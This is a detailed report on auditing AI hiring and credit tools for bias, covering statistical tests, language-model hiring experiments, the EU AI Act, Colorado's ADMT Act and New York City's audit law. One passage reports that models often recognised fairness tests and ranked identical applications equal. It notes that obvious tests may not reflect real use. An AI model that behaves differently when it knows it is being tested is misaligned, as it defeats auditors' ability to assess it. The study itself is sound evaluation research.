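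Testers can also check how much the other inputs reveal about a protected characteristic. Ceccon and colleagues train a second program to predict the characteristic from those inputs, then measure how often it can tell a random member of one group from a random member of the other. A result of 50% means the inputs reveal nothing, while a result near 100% means that deleting, for example, the applicant's sex from the data does little to hide it. A high result doesn't prove discrimination, because the tool may not use those inputs.

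### Who belongs to which group?

Employers often don't know which groups their applicants belong to. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants and gender for 52%. Bommasani and colleagues used only self-reported information and left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who gave their race. They expect their figures to understate the problem. People who fear discrimination may also be less willing to answer, so those who did may not be typical.

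The alternative is to guess, as Colorado's 2023 draft regulation for life insurers proposed. Methods of this kind typically combine surname and area using Bayes' theorem:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black residents of the state are three times as likely as white residents to live in the applicant's area. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

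Wrong guesses about race tend to shrink the measured gap. Suppose two groups of 400 people have selection rates of 20% and 30%, and the method assigns a quarter of each group to the other. The people it places in the disadvantaged group will include 300 who belong there, of whom 60 were selected, and 100 who don't, of whom 30 were selected. Their apparent rate is 22.5%, and the other group's is 27.5%, so a true ratio of 0.67 looks like 0.82 and passes the guideline. If the errors are related to success, for instance if applicants with less distinctive names do better, the estimate can be wrong in either direction. A tester can measure the error by comparing guesses with the answers of applicants who did report their race. Inferred data can reveal a large gap, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The data is also unsuitable for decisions about individuals.

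Testing one characteristic at a time can miss a disparity that affects people with a combination of two. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 30 younger women, 10 older women, 20 younger men and 30 older men. Women's selection rate is 20% and men's is 25%, a ratio of 0.80. Older people's rate is 20% and younger people's is 25%, also a ratio of 0.80. Neither ratio is below four-fifths, but older women are selected at a third of the rate of younger women or older men.

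Each extra combination leaves fewer people in every group and adds another chance of a false alarm. A tester who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one significant result by chance. Statistical corrections reduce false alarms but can also discard real gaps. In the pymetrics study, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants before the correction and 10.6% afterwards.

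### Sending the same CV twice

A *paired-application test* avoids most of these difficulties. The tester submits two applications that differ only in a detail such as the name, and records whether the tool treats them differently. The test needs no data on real applicants, and because nothing else differs, that detail must have caused any consistent gap. Economists developed the method to test human employers, but it also works for loans. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with matching incomes and credit scores, and names associated with Black or white Americans.

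Only pairs with different results carry information about the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white name succeeds, and c the number in which only the Black name does, McNemar's test uses:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. In one test of the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives 186. Most of the 24,024 pairs had matching results, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

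A paired test measures only the effect of what the tester changes between the two CVs. A test that changes men's names to women's would miss the CV tool's penalty for career breaks, because both CVs in each pair would contain the same break. A tester can vary the break instead and measure the penalty directly, but then needs data on real applicants to find out whether it falls mainly on women. Paired tests are therefore better than counts of real outcomes at finding direct discrimination, but worse at finding indirect discrimination.

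### Do language models discriminate?

The GPT-3.5-turbo figures come from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, in which Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same test on 14 language models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager for about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts and answer yes or no to one applicant at a time. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white names. Its gap was 2.12 points, compared with 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

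By contrast, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no significant difference in any of its 36 planned comparisons between groups, after correction. The study sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or refused them, and ranked them four at a time. In hiring, the shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for white ones, with a 95% interval from 0.5 lower to 0.2 higher. Ratings were slightly higher for Black names, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale. When the researchers planted gaps of known size in the medical rankings, they recovered large ones well but could not reliably detect small ones. They also couldn't rule out a small ranking penalty in lending.

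The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026. But both studies appear to include the same Qwen model, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test, so age can't be the whole reason. The choice of applications probably matters too, because a name can change a yes-or-no answer only when the applicant is near the borderline. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each field, and thousands of different job adverts will produce more borderline cases than that.

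The way a test presents applications can affect the results. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or gender. When they showed a model four identical applications with names from different groups, it ranked them all equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, models identified a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. When the applications also differed in quality, models volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time. An obvious test may therefore show nothing about how a model behaves in actual use. But the equal rankings don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed.

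The wording of the job advert can reverse the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured non-white candidates when the advert used inclusive language and penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. The study gave the models an explicit demographic label, which is a stronger signal than a name.

With this many choices, a tester can easily find one striking figure. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), one of 34 selection-rate ratios fell below four-fifths. A Claude Sonnet model selected 50.0% of applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.774. *AgentFairBench* treats this as a screening result because it came from only 24 invented profiles.

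Testers can also create a gap by accident. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, rewording the instructions seemed to shift the results against Black names by 0.32 points. But the two groups of names had been attached to different applications, and the effect almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for this, much as the Denver gap disappeared within each role.

An employer cannot learn from any of these studies whether the CV tool it bought is fair. A useful paired test would run that tool with the employer's own job adverts and its recruiters' question format.

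### Looking for a less discriminatory version

Once a test finds a gap, the next step is to check whether another version of the tool works as well with a smaller gap. Raghavan and Kim describe the usual method, in which developers compare selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to the gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes the test. They worry that a developer who does this mechanically learns to pass the test without understanding why the gap arose.

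A better search records both job performance and the gap on CVs not used in training. This example adds a third version to the provider's test on 600 strong applicants, 100 of whom have career breaks. The figures are invented.

| Version | Strong applicants found | Found among those with a break | Found among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 of 600 | 50% | 70% |
| Without length of breaks | 410 of 600 | 65% | 69% |
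| Also without total years of experience | 402 of 600 | 67% | 67% |

The original is the worst on both measures, so the choice is between the other two. Removing years of experience closes the remaining gap but loses eight strong applicants, though a difference that small could be chance. A provider that tries 50 versions will also find some that look good by chance, so it should retest the best-scoring one on new CVs.

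How much performance an employer must give up is a legal question. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sided with employers in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion written for the EEOC on 9 June 2026. In the office's view, the person suing must prove that the alternative is equally effective, including in cost, and an alternative of reasonably debatable effectiveness is not enough. An employer using the version without breaks could then keep it. Even before this opinion, very few cases succeeded by pointing to an alternative, according to Raghavan and Kim.

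The opinion also makes searching for alternatives riskier, because it treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. But an applicant has to show that an alternative has less impact, which requires comparing groups. An employer faces less risk if it can document a job-related reason for each change, as it could for career breaks.

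### What a gap proves in law

In an American disparate impact case, even a large and reliable gap in selection rates only requires the employer to justify the practice that produced it. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a selection-rate ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger that requirement. Courts have rejected claims with lower ratios because the samples were small, and an employer with a higher ratio may still have to justify its practice.

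The Denver employer's overall figures, a ratio of 0.67 and a z of 3.5, would give its lawyers reason for concern. The employer could respond that the gap does not persist within each role, which would leave an applicant with little argument against the CV tool. She might still have a case against the software that suggested vacancies. Even if the gap had persisted within each role, the employer could have won by justifying the tool's criteria. A gap between groups does not prove that anyone intended to discriminate, or that a particular woman would have got an interview under a fairer tool.

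A consistent gap in a paired test is closer to proof of direct discrimination, because the name alone changed the result. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a recent Supreme Court ruling that Title VII gives majority and minority groups the same protection against unequal treatment, so an employer whose language model favours Black or female names also has a legal problem.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wants a statistical gap to count for less, arguing that disparate impact should serve only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and it considers the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. Its opinion does not cover age claims, such as the one against Workday. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders replied that the opinion departs from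 Supreme Court precedent and relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Their objection is strong, and neither the opinion nor Trump's 2025 order binds the courts.

The four-fifths guideline may soon lose the support of the EEOC, its main sponsor. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July, which has limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Rescission would remove a familiar benchmark, but employers could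 still be liable because the four-fifths ratio was never the legal test.

EU equality directives have no such benchmark to lose, so an employer in Lyon can't treat a ratio of 0.81 as a pass.

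## Who checks compliance, and is an outside audit required?

Neither law requires an outside audit of the CV tool. Under the EU AI Act, the providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products, and only providers of certain biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Colorado's ADMT Act requires no assessment. Regulators in both places can investigate a tool once it is in use, and EU regulators have broad powers to examine the tool and its data. Colorado's legislature gave its attorney general funding for 0.4 of an additional full-time position.

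### How a provider assesses its own system

For hiring, credit, insurance, education and benefits systems, the conformity assessment follows Annex VI, a procedure called *internal control*. The provider carries out three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk, data, human oversight and accuracy.
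3. It verifies that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

For example, if the risk file records that developers removed the length of career breaks from the CV tool's inputs, someone should confirm that the version on sale does not use it.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database. It must keep the documentation and the declaration for ten years. If it substantially modifies the system, it must repeat the assessment.

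No regulator has to read the file before the first sale. Annex VI doesn't require the people doing the checks to be independent of the developers, so the head of product who accepted the CV tool's remaining risk could also approve the whole assessment. Buscemi and colleagues point out that self-assessment and outside assessment both require verifiable evidence, from design through monitoring after sale. But a provider that assesses itself decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

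### When a notified body takes part

As the European Parliament and Council explain in the Omnibus's preamble, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can need a notified body. They include systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in a crowd, systems that sort people by sensitive traits, and systems that recognise emotions. (Software that reads job applicants' emotions from their faces doesn't get this far. The Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission applies that ban to recruitment.)

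The provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise it must follow Annex VII.

Under Annex VII, the provider sends its technical documentation and the documents on its quality management system to a notified body, which examines them. The notified body gets full access to the training and test data where its task requires it. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. A system that passes gets a certificate valid for up to four years, and the notified body then audits the provider periodically. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. For systems that police,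 immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The Commission can extend all or part of this procedure to hiring tools and other Annex III systems without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Parliament or the Council can veto the change.

Notified bodies have limited capacity to assess AI systems. The Act's rules on these bodies have applied since August 2025, but the codes that define which systems each body may assess came only with the Omnibus in July 2026. The Omnibus lets a body that already certifies products such as medical devices make a single application under both the AI Act and the rules for those products. White & Case add that some of these bodies may assess high-risk AI temporarily while they await designation. They must apply by 28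 January 2028. This transitional power covers only AI in regulated products, so it does not help a company that makes face-recognition software.

### What standards do, and which ones exist

A harmonised standard turns a general duty, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into specific steps. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the text against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for citation in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a provider that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means a regulator must treat the provider as complying with the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance in another way.

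CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation of that standard to 14 October. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft reached public comment more than eight months late.

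| Subject | Duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Article 17 | EN 18286, cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | Article 9 | In development |
| Data quality and bias | Article 10 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Draft; publication listed for January 2027 |

EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its procedures, so a provider can follow all of it and still sell a CV tool that marks down women. Following it creates no presumption that the tool's data, accuracy or risks meet the AI Act's requirements. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is therefore an exaggeration. Following the standard also isn't enough to let the maker of a face-recognition system choose internal control. If the duties applied today, that company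 would need a notified body, so the late standards add to the demand for notified bodies, which are also behind schedule.

To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that these standards could skip the usual final vote if the enquiry, an earlier round of comments and voting, went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When the final vote is skipped, any comments from the enquiry will go into the next version. A first standard on bias could therefore be published with faults that reviewers had already pointed out, and providers could rely on it if the Commission cited it despite them.

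The experts who draft standards often work for companies that will have to follow them, so it is important to know who wrote what. A standard on bias may settle questions that the Act leaves open, such as which groups a provider should compare. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission on 27 November to make the development of AI standards more transparent. During her investigation, she had also asked the Commission how inclusive the process was.

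### Was the delay justified?

According to the Omnibus's preamble, keeping the old date without the standards and national authorities in place would have raised costs significantly and risked the duties not being applied effectively.

This argument is somewhat persuasive, because a provider that designed its tests in early 2026 might have had to redo them once the standards appeared, and in some countries it would have had no regulator to ask. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

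Critics objected to the delay and to the wider package of digital law changes that included it. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions attacked the package as a rollback of digital rights. In January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies expressed concern about postponing core duties while AI was developing so quickly. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

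The data protection bodies had the stronger argument, at least for deployers. An employer can tell applicants that software will score them without a technical standard. A provider can also count how many women its tool rejects without one, though it might reasonably want to know which measure a regulator will accept.

The loss of protection will also last longer than the sixteen-month delay, because every CV tool launched during the delay can benefit from the exemption for old designs, and some may stay in use for many years.

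The new date is fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption on 12 July. At that speed, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by the end of August 2027 for them to be cited by the time the duties start, and providers would still have no time to apply them. The law firm COBALT advises companies to keep working towards compliance without waiting for the Commission's model documents.

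### What EU regulators can see

A national market surveillance authority usually regulates the employer or provider. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to that authority. For a bank's credit-scoring tool, the regulator is normally the national financial supervisor.

The Omnibus made the AI Office in Brussels the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Office is also the sole supervisor of AI built into very large online platforms. It therefore supervises a chatbot company that sells a hiring tool built on its own model, and LinkedIn for hiring software built into its platform. National authorities supervise companies whose CV tools run on another company's model, and employers that buy any of these tools. If a national authority suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office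 of breaking the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

Articles 74 and 77 determine what the authorities can obtain.

| Material | Market surveillance authority | Body that protects fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Full access, as far as its task requires | Access through the market surveillance authority, where its mandate requires |
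| Training and test data | Full access, remotely if appropriate | No express right |
| New tests | Can test the system | Can ask for tests if the documents don't settle whether someone broke the law |
| Source code | Only if necessary, and after other checks have failed or proved insufficient | No express right |

With these powers, a regulator could rerun the CV tool's test on the 12,000 applications that recruiters had read and check whether the gap for career breaks fell to four points. It can also inspect a company's premises without warning. If the regulator finds that the tool breaks the rules, it can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall the tool.

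Before the Omnibus, the Act let fundamental-rights bodies, such as national equality bodies, demand documents directly from companies. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents from the company if necessary. The authority must respond "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in days. Sending requests through the authority may spare companies duplicate requests, but in a country that has not set up its authority, the equality body has nobody to ask. Fundamental-rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

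### Fines, and the people to impose them

Most breaches by providers or deployers carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for banned uses of AI, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving a regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A large provider with a damaging test report could therefore risk a smaller fine for hiding the report than for the fault it reveals, although a regulator that discovered both could punish both.

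The 3% ceiling covers deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. If a bank skips that assessment, the penalty depends on its country's law. Each country also decides whether and how much to fine its public bodies, so a benefits office may face no fine. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them.

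Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Nearly a year later, the Omnibus's preamble still referred to their "delayed establishment", though it gave no count of the late states. Buscemi and colleagues likewise describe readiness across the member states as uneven. States must also report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' funding and staffing. The next reports are due by August 2027, four months before the duties for hiring and credit tools begin, which leaves little time to fill any staff shortages they reveal.

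### Colorado's single enforcer

Colorado's Consumer Protection Act normally lets the attorney general, local district attorneys and, in some cases, private individuals sue companies. The General Assembly allowed only the attorney general to enforce the ADMT Act's duties. An applicant who never gets her letter can complain to the attorney general but can't force an investigation.

The attorney general can use the Consumer Protection Act's ordinary powers, including subpoenas for documents. The ADMT Act adds no express right to training data, source code or tests. That fits a law about notices and letters, since an investigator can check whether an employer sent a letter without examining the model.

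A company that can fix a violation normally has sixty days to do so. Suppose an employer did not know it had to write to rejected applicants, and receives a notice on 1 June 2027. If it sends the missing letters by 31 July, it will probably owe nothing, even though some applicants learn about the tool months after someone else got the job. A company that repeatedly violates the Act can lose those sixty days, but the Act doesn't define "repeatedly", so it is unclear whether an employer that fails to send 570 letters has violated it once or 570 times.

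This *cure period* ends on 1 January 2030, when the attorney general will be able to sue without first offering one. The same clause ends a duty to report every January from 2028 on how many lawsuits were filed, how many cure periods were offered and how many companies missed them. Only the 2028 and 2029 reports will therefore be compulsory, so the legislature is guaranteed figures on how companies respond to warnings, but not on what happens once warnings are no longer required.

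The ADMT Act does not set its own penalties, so the maximum is $20,000 per violation, as under the 2024 Act. The Consumer Protection Act raises this to $50,000 if the victim is 60 or older, and each affected consumer can count as a separate violation. Courts rarely have reason to impose the maximum, and they may reduce a penalty if the company fixed the problem within 60 days of written notice.

For the financial year 2026–27, the legislature appropriated $46,190 for the attorney general's department, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of an extra post, or about two days' work a week. The department also has its existing lawyers, and the law applies for only six months of that year, but the small appropriation suggests that lawmakers expected few investigations. For now, the federal court order in xAI's case prevents the attorney general from opening any.

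### Should an outside audit be compulsory?

The EU Act's preamble justifies self-assessment mainly on practical grounds. Certifiers have long experience with product safety but much less with hiring or credit software, so the Act limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The provider also knows its system best and can test each update at once, while an outsider may need weeks to understand it.

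The lack of standards strengthens this defence. Without an agreed measure of bias, one auditor could pass the CV tool because it selects men and women at similar rates, while another could fail it because it rejects more of the strong female candidates than of the strong male ones. An auditor who tests the tool before sale also can't predict who will apply to each employer or where the employer will set the cut-off.

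Compulsory audits could also leave the market to the largest vendors, which can spread the cost over more customers. If an audit costs €50,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers can recover it by charging each of them €50, while a start-up with five customers would have to charge each of them €10,000.

The main argument against self-assessment is that the provider profits if its tool passes. The provider picks the test data, sets the thresholds and judges the results, and an employer normally never sees the technical documentation. The threat of a fine offsets this incentive only if inspections are common enough. If a provider has a 2% chance each year of an inspection that would lead to a €3 million fine, its expected cost is €60,000 a year, which may be less than the cost of fixing the tool. An outside assessor who examined every tool before sale would remove most of the provider's chance of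 avoiding inspection.

However, an assessor who depends on the provider for fees may be lenient. One possible solution is in the Omnibus, which lets the AI Office appoint independent auditors to help monitor the systems it supervises and recover its costs from a company it finds in breach. National authorities could use the same arrangement to check a random sample of hiring tools each year, starting with the most widely sold. That would need far fewer assessors than auditing every tool, and the provider would not choose its own examiner. Most tools would still go unexamined, so the regulator would have to publish its findings to influence the rest.

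An audit requirement alone would achieve little in Colorado. An auditor checking compliance with the ADMT Act would read notices, letters and manuals, and could approve all of them even if the tool rejected twice as many women as men. The legislature would first have to specify what the auditor should measure, as New York City did when it required annual bias audits of hiring tools.

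## What does an auditor examine, and have mandatory audits worked?

An auditor of the CV tool checks the provider's claims against the software, its records and how people use it. New York City was the first place to make employers hire outside auditors for such tools. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish a bias audit every year. Few have done so, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

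### Four jobs that people call auditing

An *internal reviewer* works for the provider and carries out the checks that the EU AI Act requires before sale. The reviewer can read the code and question the developers. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders still don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

A *consultant* helps the provider prepare its file, for instance by drafting the risk assessment or running missing tests. This may well improve the tool, but a consultant who later audits the file is checking their own work.

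A *notified body* can refuse to certify a system. Verma and colleagues include hiring tools among the systems these bodies evaluate, but hiring tools currently need only internal control.

An *independent bias auditor*, a role created by New York City's law, measures how a tool's results differ between groups. A good result does not show whether the provider keeps proper logs or has secured the tool against attack.

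### Auditing the CV tool

Suppose the maker of the CV tool hires an independent auditor, and one of its customers lets her see its hiring records. She sets her criteria before she sees any results. Each has to be specific enough to test, so she checks whether strong applicants with and without career breaks reach the shortlist at rates within five percentage points of each other, rather than whether the tool is "fair". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for New York audits under three headings: disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. It treats the last two as prerequisites for measuring disparate impact properly. A selection rate, for example, is hard to interpret if nobody recorded which version of the tool produced it.

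She then confirms which version of the tool, settings, types of job and dates the audit covers. She also has to decide whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If the tool scores men and women alike but the recruiter skips CVs with career breaks, only an audit of the whole process will find the problem. New York's rules leave this choice open, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

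The slowest part of an audit is tracing each claim in the documentation to evidence. Buscemi and colleagues sort checks by whether they examine the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. To check a claim that version 4.2 of a system for scoring CVs ignores the length of career breaks, the auditor can look at the list of inputs in the training data, the training record for that version, and the approval of the change. She can also score two CVs that differ only in the length of a break. If she finds only a sentence in the manual, she should report the claim as unsupported rather than false.

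Next she re-runs the provider's tests on the same 12,000 CVs to check whether the provider reported its results honestly, and then on CVs she has chosen herself to check whether those results hold for other applicants. If the gap is 4 points on the original CVs, as reported, but 11 on the new ones, the provider was honest about its results, but its test made the tool look better than it is, perhaps by luck.

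She also samples individual decisions. In Denver she might draw 60 rejections at random and follow each one from the CV to the score to the letter, checking that the letter left within thirty days and gave the reasons that actually lowered the score. If all 60 letters are correct, some of the others may still be wrong, but she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the letters are. If 5% were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors only about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

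Then the auditor interviews the recruiters, preferably before showing them the logs. A recruiter may sincerely say she often looks at CVs ranked below the top 30 when, according to the log, she opened only two of them in three months.

An auditor's report should state the criteria, the version of the tool, the evidence and anything the auditor couldn't examine. The auditor can defend a specific finding, such as "no gap above five points for office jobs in version 4.2, January to June", but not a general claim that "the tool is free of bias", which the vendor would like to advertise.

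### Where the evidence comes from

The two laws leave her with very different files.

| What she checks | EU AI Act | Colorado's ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Instructions for use, technical documentation | Developer's statement of uses and known limitations |
| Version and changes | Technical documentation, quality management records | Notices of material updates; change logs, if kept |
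| Training data | Provenance, and the examination for bias | Categories of data, as far as the developer knows them |
| Test results | Signed and dated test reports | None required |
| Individual decisions | Automatic logs | Letters after adverse outcomes, and records showing compliance |
| Human review | Oversight measures; logs, if they show what the recruiter opened | Notes that the employer keeps to show independent review |
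| Effects on people's rights | Provider's risk file; deployer's impact assessment, where required | None required |

In the EU, an employer has to keep its logs for only six months, so an auditor who comes once a year may find that half of the year's logs are gone.

Neither law gives an auditor hired by a company her own right of access to any of this material, so her contract has to grant it. The documents may also be poor. Verma and colleagues report that developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to see documentation as slow and optional.

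### How much access is enough?

An auditor who sees only the tool's outputs can submit CVs and record the scores. She can show that a longer career break lowers a score and, if she knows which groups real applicants belong to, compare selection rates. She can't establish why the tool gives those scores, or whether the version she tested is the one employers use.

An auditor with access to data and logs can repeat the provider's tests, look for wrong labels in the training data, and check whether recruiters opened the CVs they rejected. This is probably the most useful kind of access for auditing a hiring tool, because it covers the applicants and the recruiter as well as the software.

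With access to the model's internals, such as its code and weights, the auditor can confirm which inputs enter the calculation. If the tool adds up weighted features, this is enough to settle the question about career breaks in an afternoon. But if the tool is built on a large language model, she would still need experiments to learn what changes the score, even with all of its billions of weights. The internals also don't show where each employer sets its cut-off.

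Auditors in New York often struggle to get the data they need from employers and vendors. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 people involved in the city's audits, describes "enormous practical and cultural challenges" in getting it. One reason is that the law binds employers, who mostly rent their tools and have never seen the training data.

Vendors want to protect trade secrets, and CVs contain a lot of personal information. A confidentiality agreement partly addresses these concerns. The auditor can also send her test program to the vendor and receive only the totals, but she then has to trust that the vendor ran it on the right data. Sending the program may be her only option for data on ethnic origin, because the EU Act bans sharing it.

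The conflict of interest created by payment is harder to solve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* points out that under the New York law the auditor's customer is the employer. The law disqualifies auditors with a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome, but it doesn't disqualify auditors who hope the employer will hire them again the next year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of the New York law, cites research on air pollution which found that both companies and their outside auditors reported false data.

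*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) recommends formally evaluating algorithmic auditors and possibly accrediting them. This would help against incompetence, but clients would still pay their own auditors, so it would work better alongside a rule requiring auditors to send their full reports to the regulator as well as to the client.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies in New York City from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

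The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. It leaves out age and disability, so it would have produced no data relevant to the age claims against Workday. The law also sets no limit on the gap in selection rates between groups, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating this law.

Applicants can request another selection process, but according to *Null Compliance* the employer may refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says instead that applicants can opt out by making this request.

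The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A tool is covered if a recruiter reads only the 30 CVs it ranks highest, but probably not if the recruiter reads every CV and gives the score no more weight than the interview. *Auditing Work* attributes this narrow definition to industry lobbying and reports that most companies considered their tools exempt.

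The prescribed measure can also miss a gap between groups. The auditor compares selection rates for tools that select people, and the share of each group scoring above the median for tools that score them. Suppose 300 women and 300 men apply, and 138 of the women and 162 of the men score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths guideline. But if the recruiter reads only the top 30 CVs, and 12 of those are from women and 18 from men, women's CVs are read at 0.67 times the rate of men's, which is below the guideline.

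### Few published audits, for many possible reasons

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

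The students' results don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or be keeping the audit private. The absence of a notice is even weaker evidence, because employers may send notices by email or post and the students didn't apply for any jobs. The study calls this situation *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

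If 100 employers have published no audit report, the number missing a required audit could be anywhere from zero to 100. It would be zero if 90 of them use no covered tool and the other ten have had theirs audited but kept the reports private. It would be 100 if they all use covered tools and have never tested them.

Several audit firms told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. The clients' lawyers may well have advised this. A single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive lawsuit. DLA Piper now suggests that employers consider having lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which would generally keep that review's findings from the other side in a lawsuit.

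The published audits are therefore unlikely to be typical. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the students' reports were below 0.8, although auditors had said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Auditors have a financial interest in this claim, but they have also seen the unpublished results. One employer had taken down its report before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

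The researchers emailed the employers to check for anything the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. This may be the clearest sign in the study that the law changed anyone's behaviour, but the change wasn't necessarily an improvement, because nobody audits the recruiters who took over the work.

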